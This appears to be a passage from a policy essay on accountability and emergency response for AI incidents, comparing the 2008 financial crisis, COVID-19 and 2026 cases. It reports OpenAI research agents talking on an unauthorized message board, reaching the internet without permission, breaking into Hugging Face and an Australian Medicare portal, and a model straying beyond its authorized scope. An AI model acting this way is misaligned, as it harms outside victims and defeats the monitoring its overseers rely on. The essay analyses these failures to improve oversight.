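The law still leaves room for the excuses Thompson described. The main federal anti-hacking law requires intent, and no court has decided whose intent counts when an AI system breaks in without a person telling it to. Companies in California can't blame the AI itself, but the Cyprus Mail article explains that they can still argue that others share responsibility. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

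### Deciding in advance who will answer

A government could name a default duty-holder, who must answer for safety unless the law clearly gives the duty to someone else. After Grenfell, Britain did this for occupied high-rise buildings in England. Each building must have an "accountable person" who manages the risk of fire and structural collapse, and if there are several, one is the principal accountable person. For tests of unreleased models, the developer would be the obvious choice, because it can refuse to hand over a model until it has checked the test environment. The contractor should still have its own duty to contain the test, or it might leave all the checking to the developer.

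Joint liability would help victims get compensation. Suppose a breach during a safety test costs a hospital $100 million, and a court finds the developer 50 percent responsible, the evaluator 40 percent and the cloud host 10 percent. The evaluator can pay only $5 million. If each company owes only its own share, the hospital gets $65 million. Under joint liability, it can collect the full $100 million from the developer, which can then recover $10 million from the host and $5 million from the evaluator. The developer ends up paying $85 million instead of $50 million, so it has a strong reason to check its evaluator's work and finances. But the hospital could also collect everything from the cloud host, which might then stop hosting safety tests. Joint liability is also less useful in a catastrophe, where the damages could exceed what all the companies together can pay.

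The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and make companies jointly liable when they are responsible for the same damage. The rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim compensation, so the rules wouldn't help a company whose systems an AI model had broken into.

A duty to share warnings would help both to prevent failures and to explain them. An evaluator that found a fault in one customer's test would have a few days to tell a regulator and every customer who might have the same fault. Every evaluation could leave what SC Media calls a "receipt", so that it is clear whom to warn. Software engineers keep similar records of which version they installed, how they configured it and who approved it. Irregular also wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. A warning can contain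 secrets or show attackers a weakness, so the first notice might have to be brief and confidential. But confidentiality needs a time limit, as the British government's unpublished 2001 fire test shows.

### A named owner, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures that would make it harder to avoid responsibility by pointing to other people's decisions. The first is to name a person who owns each consequential decision. Before anyone acts on the decision, a record would set out who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would add the outcome later. A public summary would name the decision owner, but the names of people who objected would stay confidential. Every AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

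Second, each developer would have an outside supervisor on site, with a written right to halt certain actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive. A concern would go first to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that such powers have no effect unless someone uses them. Switzerland's bank regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

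Finally, each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next big step. Comparing the two times would show whether a company keeps starting new models before dealing with the problems it found in the last one. The comparison wouldn't measure safety, because a long review can still be done badly.

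These measures would weaken the usual excuses. A manager couldn't claim not to have known after receiving a written warning, or to have had no choice after being given the power to stop a release. The measures would have helped less in Meta's case, at least at first. A record could have shown whether anyone had asked for proof that the test was offline, but a supervisor couldn't have stopped a breach that nobody had noticed.

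A developer could publish the names, the times and its own rule without waiting for anyone. The supervisor's power to stop work would require a contract, and eventually a law, because a company could withdraw from the contract when that power mattered most. Rosenbacke and colleagues support their proposal with governance theory and fifty older practices, such as referees and quarantine, which they call "principles, not proof". Three of the researchers also work on tools for this kind of decision review. No frontier developer has tried the full proposal, so nobody knows how well it would work.

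Naming individuals could create scapegoats. A company might put a mid-level manager's name on a decision that investors and executives had already made inevitable. People who fear blame may also choose whatever is easiest to defend, like surgeons who refuse very sick patients to keep their death rates down.

Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that naming an owner keeps responsibility for a decision from getting lost in a committee, and that one person shouldn't carry the blame for a whole institution's failure. The owner would have to be senior. After a serious failure, a review would examine the institution as well as the owner, and would judge how the owner made the decision rather than its outcome. An owner who disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing would have a good defense even if the decision ended badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that this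 reduces the problem without removing it, and that some failures can't be traced to one decision or person.

Their answer is reasonable, but reviewers would find it hard to apply. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rate the same decision as worse when they know it turned out badly. That bias would be much stronger after a catastrophe. Grenfell also shows why reviewers have to look beyond the person named on the form. The surveyor who handled the tower for the council told the inquiry that he had been responsible for up to 130 projects at once. He made serious mistakes, but someone else decided how many surveyors the council employed.

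## Who acts in an emergency? Lessons from 2008, COVID-19 and the AI incidents of 2026

Lawsuits and inquiries settle who should answer for a failure after it is over. During an emergency, someone has to notice the danger, decide what to do and have the power to do it. Officials can lose days working out who should act when authority is divided, but when a single body holds it, everyone may have to wait for that body even if it is slow or wrong. Both problems arose in the financial crisis of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and the AI incidents of 2026 were a smaller test of the same kind. For each, it helps to ask who saw the first signs, who could act, how long they took, and whether having several bodies act at once was useful.

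### Northern Rock and its three authorities

In 2007, three British bodies shared responsibility for the banks. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England looked after the financial system as a whole, and the Treasury controlled public money. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Newcastle, depended mainly on borrowing from financial markets, which froze on 9 August. The bank told the FSA on 13 August that it was in trouble, and the FSA told the Bank of England and the Treasury the next day.

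They spent most of the next month hoping for a buyer. When none appeared, they agreed that the Bank of England would lend to Northern Rock, but the BBC broke the news on the evening of 13 September, before the official announcement. Savers began queuing the next morning, with good reason, since deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000. The run ended after the chancellor, Alistair Darling, guaranteed the bank's deposits on 17 September.

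*The Run on the Rock* (2008), the House of Commons Treasury Committee's report on the run on Northern Rock, blamed the bank's directors most, and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) for supervising them badly. It also criticized the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA for not having a guarantee ready after weeks of warning. The committee found that outsiders couldn't tell which of the three was leading, and when it asked the governor of the Bank of England who was in charge, he asked what they meant by "in charge".

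All three authorities knew about the problem within about a day, so a lack of information didn't cause the delay. Each had a different part of the solution. The FSA knew the state of the bank, the Bank of England could lend, and only the chancellor could put taxpayers' money at risk.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG

American officials had longer to prepare for the failure of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank. After its rival Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put staff inside Lehman alongside those of Lehman's main regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. By the weekend of 13 September, Lehman was about to run out of cash. Barclays, a British bank, was interested in buying it but needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's trades. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) would not waive the vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy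 on 15 September.

Federal Reserve officials later said that they could not legally save Lehman because it lacked enough collateral for a loan. The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). He concludes that Lehman probably had enough collateral, and that Fed officials deferred to the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, who made the real decision although the law gave him no say over the Fed's lending.

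The next day, the Fed lent $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold huge amounts of protection against mortgage losses. The Fed did not supervise AIG. State regulators oversaw its insurance companies, and the Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the parent company. New York's insurance regulator was prepared to let AIG draw $20 billion from its subsidiaries, but that was not nearly enough, and only the Fed could lend the rest immediately.

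Parallel action was useful when governments coordinated or learned from each other. Six central banks cut interest rates together on 8 October 2008. On the same day, Britain announced a plan to put public money into its banks, and euro-area governments and the United States adopted similar plans within a week. But Ireland had not consulted its neighbors on 30 September, when it guaranteed the deposits and most of the debts of six banks. Savers moved money from British banks to Irish ones, and other governments felt pressure to offer their own guarantees.

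### What the reforms centralized

In 2009, Britain gave the Bank of England the power to take over failing banks. A 2012 law abolished the Financial Services Authority and put the Bank in charge of keeping banks sound. A separate agency now regulates how financial firms treat their customers, and the Treasury still controls public money. The chancellor can give the Bank orders if a crisis puts that money at risk.

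The United States kept its many regulators and added a council, chaired by the Treasury secretary, to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, can now wind down a large financial company, but usually only if the FDIC and the Fed both recommend it and the Treasury secretary approves after consulting the president. The Fed also needs the secretary's approval for emergency lending.

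The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, 10 March 2023, tested both systems. By Monday morning, the Bank of England had sold the British subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The Fed, the FDIC and the Treasury secretary had agreed by Sunday evening to protect all of the American bank's depositors. The divided system was about as fast as the centralized one, probably because the law already specified who had to agree. It had acted much more slowly before the failure. The Fed's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

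### One faulty test and fifty buyers

People noticed COVID-19 quickly. Doctors in Wuhan saw unusual pneumonia cases in December 2019, and disease-tracking networks outside China had picked up reports by the end of the month. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. In its review of the world's reaction, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought the WHO could have done so about a week earlier. But the declaration did not oblige governments to do much, and many spent February, which the panel called a lost month, waiting to see what would happen.

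In the United States, a mistake by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) delayed COVID-19 testing by other laboratories. The CDC designed a test and began sending it to state and local laboratories in early February, but within days many of them found that one component gave false results. Hospital and university laboratories could have used their own tests, but the government's declaration of a health emergency meant they first needed authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA relaxed this rule on 29 February, about three weeks after the first reports of the fault. Meanwhile, researchers running a flu study in Seattle had tested their samples without permission and found the virus in a local teenager.

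The CDC's mistake would have mattered much less if other laboratories had already been using different tests. South Korea found its first case at about the same time as the United States, and it approved a private company's test on 4 February.

A few weeks later, the United States had the opposite problem. President Trump told governors to try to get ventilators and masks themselves, and they bid against one another, and sometimes against the federal government, for the same shipments. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's governor, compared it to bidding on eBay against fifty other states. High prices can encourage companies to produce more, but a new factory takes months, and until then a state that outbid its neighbor only shifted the shortage to that neighbor. In May, New York and six nearby states agreed to buy supplies together.

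These cases suggest that several bodies should work in parallel when they are searching for something they can all use, such as a working test. When they are competing for a fixed supply, a single buyer or an agreed way of sharing works better.

The clearest example is the US government's Operation Warp Speed, which backed six vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies. Regulators authorized two of them in December 2020 and a third in February 2021. Another produced a weak immune response in older people and fell months behind. Suppose each candidate had a 40 percent chance of success. Backing only one would have left a 60 percent chance of getting no vaccine. Backing six would have reduced that to about 5 percent (0.6⁶) if their outcomes were independent, or about 22 percent (0.6³) if the two candidates for each technology always succeeded or failed together.

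One government paid for all six vaccine candidates, so Warp Speed isn't an example of many centers of authority. A central body can run parallel experiments if it doesn't pick a winner early. Several governments did fund candidates independently, but the rich ones then bought most of the early doses, repeating the states' bidding war on a global scale.

### A lead in name only

Britain's emergency system puts one department in charge of each kind of crisis. The health department was already responsible for pandemics before COVID-19, but this arrangement didn't work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that a single department could not run an emergency that affected schools, borders, prisons and the whole economy. The government had also planned mainly for flu. The inquiry recommended putting the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, in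 charge of such emergencies and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's second main report, in November 2025, judged that the governments of the UK had done "too little, too late". The prime minister imposed a lockdown in England on 23 March 2020. According to modeling the inquiry cited, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the prime minister clearly had enough power to act sooner than he did.

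### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI had both the information and the power to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe a series of missed chances:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
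- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the message board and decided not to stop the evaluation.
- **5 July:** After an outage, the security team opened an incident, made repairs and let evaluations resume. The leaders responsible didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
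- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and ended it within two days, according to Tom's Hardware. It reported the attack to the police and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI still hadn't realized that its own agents were responsible. It found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already canceled them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its role the next day.

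Parallel detection therefore worked. Hugging Face could protect itself without waiting for OpenAI, but it couldn't stop agents running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluations nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. All the missed warnings were inside one company, which shows that putting authority in a single organization doesn't guarantee that its staff will share what they know.

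Outside institutions mostly became involved afterwards. OpenAI (2026) had its board's safety committee oversee the review and brought in the security company CrowdStrike and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. The technical report and the nonprofits' findings came out on 26 August. By then, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

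OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default that apparently applied on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate knowing what to look for, so the system may do less well against a new kind of failure.

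### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending also got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and texts. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, while reviewing old runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws.

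Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the flaw only on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public five days later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

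The portal closed 88 days after the agent's visit. OpenAI took the first 83 of those days, 54 to document the incident and another 29 to send the email. Better coordination in Canberra would therefore have saved at most five days. OpenAI says the agent did not access any patient records, but nobody in Australia could have known that in June.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted more facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Any system that relies on many watchers has a serious weakness if the victim isn't one of them.

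On 18 September, Services Australia's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A government that has just learned of an incident may need time to fix the flaw, but secrecy can also leave other possible victims unwarned. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

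### Many detectors and a lead named in advance

These cases point to a design in which many bodies watch for danger but one, named in advance for each kind of emergency, decides when to stop a system. It would need four rules:

1. Anyone who finds a serious problem tells the lead and the organizations at risk within a fixed time, even if the facts are incomplete.
2. The lead can order a short pause. A second institution has to approve any extension.
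3. If the lead does not respond by a deadline, a named deputy at another institution can order the pause.
4. Nobody needs the lead's permission to investigate, warn others or protect their own systems.

The last rule is there because a lead that also controls who may look for the danger can make everyone share its mistake, as the CDC did. The deputy is there because a lead may hesitate, as Britain's prime minister did, or be too close to a company. The lead also needs legal power over everyone it has to direct, which Britain's health department lacked.

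For AI, the first lead would be a named person at the developer who can stop a run at any hour, with a government official above them. If a case crossed borders, the government of the country where the model was running would order the pause, and the victim's government would protect the victim. In the Medicare case, an American official would have dealt with OpenAI and an Australian official would have closed the portal.

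| Emergency | First warning to main action | What the design could have improved | What might still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | 35 days, to the guarantee | The lead could have prepared a guarantee before announcing the loan | The bank would still have needed a buyer or public money |
| Lehman Brothers | Six months, to bankruptcy | Officials could have settled in advance who would decide on a loan | The lead might have refused to lend |
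| US virus tests | About three weeks, to the relaxed rule | Other laboratories could have started with their own tests | Some of those tests might have been inaccurate |
| Hugging Face | Nearly eight weeks, to stopping the evaluations | One person could have seen the warnings from both May and June | That person might have let the evaluation continue |
| Medicare portal | 88 days, to closing the portal | OpenAI would have had to notify Australia in August | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the incident for weeks |

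The design is better at reducing delays between institutions than at preventing bad judgment. It would have helped least with Lehman, where officials may have had the power to act and chosen not to use it. In the two AI cases, most of the improvement would come from making a pause the default and from the duty to report quickly, since a named lead can't act on an unreported incident.

Pausing by default will sometimes stop harmless work. Suppose a pause costs $100,000 and only one alert in 200 is real. Pausing every time would cost $20 million for each real incident, which is worthwhile if an incident would do more damage than that. But the harm a pause does depends on what the system is doing. A developer can restart an evaluation the next day, whereas suddenly switching off a model that hospitals rely on could hurt patients. The rule for released models would need a higher threshold or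 have to let the lead restrict a model without shutting it down.

Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency or be used for another purpose, so extending them should require the agreement of someone the lead does not control. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary renew a model's suspension without another institution's approval. As introduced, it also names no deputy who could act if the secretary did not.

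### Where reports go now

Existing reporting duties cover parts of this design. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act gives signatories between two and 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But The Next Web points out that the Act's reporting duties apply once a model is on the market, and an internal research model that OpenAI never released carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. This is a large gap, because an internal model can harm outsiders as easily as a released one.

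Under state laws in California and New York, reports go to state officials, who have no clear duty to tell a victim in another country. If a five-day deadline for notifying victims had applied to OpenAI in August, Australia would have heard by 17 August instead of 10 September. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting in Australia, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company has promised to notify affected parties immediately.

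A new bipartisan caucus in the U.S. House of Representatives plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. According to Lau and colleagues, it would use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess what went wrong and inform Congress. The caucus could help investigate, but it can't order a company to stop.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, after moving toward it for about three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a first round of talks in Switzerland in 2024, at which Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.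 The Trump administration showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

The White House announced the channel on 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let the two sides alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump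 and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. The reporting requirement is the most important condition. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry's website in June, Washington couldn't have warned Beijing before OpenAI told Washington, and OpenAI didn't document the Australian case until August.

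Triolo would start with AI agents that get into computer systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's narrower threshold, the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents probably wouldn't have led to an alert. Triolo's threshold would catch such early warnings, but it would also make each government tell a rival about weaknesses in its own systems or companies. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect that information.

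A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs, and China declined. An AI incident could be worse, because the country under attack might not believe that a rival's AI system had acted without orders. The rival's explanation would be more credible if it sent a warning before the other country discovered the intrusion.

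The two governments could test the channel with an invented incident, such as an agent entering a hospital network. They would measure how long the alert took to reach someone who could stop the model, and how long the other side took to find someone who could protect the hospital.

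## One developer can advance, but restraint needs many

A warning between governments helps only if the people who receive it can prevent what follows. One developer can build a more dangerous model without anyone's permission, but preventing that model requires every developer able to build it to hold back, including those in rival countries.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this asymmetry causes trouble even if everyone wants only the common good. Suppose ten developers could each let an AI system design its successor without human review, and that this is dangerous. Each developer studies the question honestly and has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the step is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With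 three developers it would be 14 percent, and with twenty it would be 64 percent.

These figures assume that the developers' mistakes are unrelated. If they all use the same tests, the chance that anyone goes ahead is lower, but if one does, several are likely to do so together. Real developers also want to make money, which gives them another reason to believe a profitable step is safe.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions. The winner bid more than anyone else thought the item was worth, so they may have paid too much. Similarly, the first developer to take a risky step is probably one that underestimated the risk.

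A developer that understands this can largely correct for it, according to *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If rivals could have taken the step and didn't, their restraint is evidence that it's unsafe. But for ten developers to bring the joint risk back down to 5 percent, each would have to cut its own chance of a mistake to about 0.5 percent, and would probably reject more safe steps as a result. Each would also need to know why the others held back, since they might have found a danger or just been short of chips.

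Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone on their own judgment. A group could vote, for example, or leave the decision to one member. Frontier developers have no such procedure, and a developer that defers to the others falls behind one that doesn't.

### Best efforts, weakest links and restraint

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by who has to contribute. Three of his types are useful for AI:

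| Type | Who has to act | Classic example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One capable party | Deflecting an asteroid | Finding a better safety test and publishing it |
| Weakest link | Everyone, since the least careful party determines the result | Eradicating smallpox | Protecting similar models from theft |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone, by not doing something | Not testing nuclear weapons | Not training a model that nobody can control |

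One developer can make a best effort without any agreement with others. In autumn 2026, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. After OpenAI disclosed it, Brotli's maintainers released updated versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In weakest-link problems, strong parties can help weak ones. Rich countries helped pay for smallpox vaccination in poor countries, and a well-protected developer could share security tools with a careless rival. Restraint is harder to achieve this way, because a rival with better security still has the same reasons to train its next model.

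### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This has some logic, because a pause may delay nothing if a rival is level with the developer. A developer that is three months ahead, however, can delay the next level of capability by six weeks if it pauses for that long. But if every developer follows the same policy, nobody will pause in a close race, when they are most tempted to skip safety work.

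By September, some of the people building AI wanted a way to slow down together. Employees of AI companies backed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) adopted the phrase on 12 September. Amodei thought AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

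Anthropic could admit embedded evaluators on its own, but the rest of Amodei's plan depended on other companies and governments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never released. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

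Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

OpenAI had already paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks in August. After a research model got onto the internet in September, the company suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

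On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what Anthropic had done since his first essay. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

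Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly short and supposes, for the sake of argument, that rapid self-improvement takes six generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of the length Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months.

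### What the pauses prove

Developers can evidently stop on their own while rivals keep working. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, part of the period when Anthropic was delaying its own. This refutes the strongest version of the claim that competition makes restraint impossible.

But each company had its own reasons to stop. OpenAI's agents had escaped, so carrying on unchanged would have risked more break-ins and lawsuits. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, but it used the time to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues and better protect its next model against theft. A company can justify such work to its shareholders even if no rival joins in. The delay was also partial, since Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期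 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

The pauses were also short compared with the gaps between companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer can therefore lose six weeks without falling far behind. No frontier developer has yet held back for a year while a competitor took its customers.

It is hard to measure how much a pause hurts a developer commercially. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that its September pause hurt it competitively, and that it didn't know what standards its rivals were applying. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook. However, the people who described these figures in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*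 (2026) blamed the shortfall mostly on the weak debut of a later model, GPT-6.2. Investors didn't seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

January should provide a better test. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it extends the delay after a rival has overtaken it, that will be much stronger evidence that a company can hold back alone.

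Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful about acting alone. They found that almost all of the fifty older safeguards they studied began when one party adopted one rule without waiting for the rest. But they first ask AI developers to publish who makes which decisions, and developers can do that without slowing down.

Amodei also thinks good practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says this makes other companies much more interested in those practices. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but objects that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race.

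### Chips and large markets

Restraint is easier when fewer parties have to agree to it, and controlling chips is one way to reduce the number of parties. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of those chips. A few governments can therefore decide who gets enough hardware to train a frontier model. Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would tighten American chip controls.

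Such controls do little about chips that companies have already bought or smuggled, and they weaken as training methods improve. Export controls also don't restrain frontier American companies, which have plenty of chips. A government can use its control over hardware to win the race instead of slowing it, and the Global Times interpreted Amodei's proposal that way. China has little reason to accept limits on its AI if the United States leaves its own developers free. Each new restriction also encourages China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually end the leverage that the controls provide.

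Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken chip controls further because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A shortage of chips would still limit how many copies someone could run, which would constrain a swarm of agents but hardly hinder a terrorist who needs one copy to help design a pathogen. Controls on training have to work before a developer publishes the weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

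A regulator with a large market can also bind many developers at once. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains that companies often follow EU rules worldwide when making a separate version for Europe would cost too much. A rule about how to train a model could spread this way, because training a second version would be very expensive. A rule about when to release a model probably wouldn't, because a company can release it elsewhere first. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules.

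The United States is in a stronger position because the leading developers are American, so a single law could replace an agreement among five or six rivals. In September, Amodei wanted companies to set standards voluntarily while lawmakers worked, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By November, he argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). His proposed law would let authorities halt training and internal use as well as release.

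Trump could veto such a law, and it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could therefore slow down for several months without losing its lead, but a longer slowdown would need China to join.

### Promises that bind once others join

A developer that fears falling behind can promise to slow down if others do too. In September, Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Such a promise carries little risk for a company because it has no effect until enough others join.

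Whether an agreement to show restraint takes effect depends on how many countries must join, and which ones. The Montreal Protocol could take effect once 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the ozone-depleting chemicals had joined, so no small producer could hold it up. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

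Suppose each of five developers has an 80 percent chance of joining a pause, independently of the others. If the pause requires all five, it has a 33 percent chance of starting. If any four are enough, the chance rises to 74 percent. But the fifth might then continue development, so the other four would need to be well ahead of it, or a government would need to be able to restrain it.

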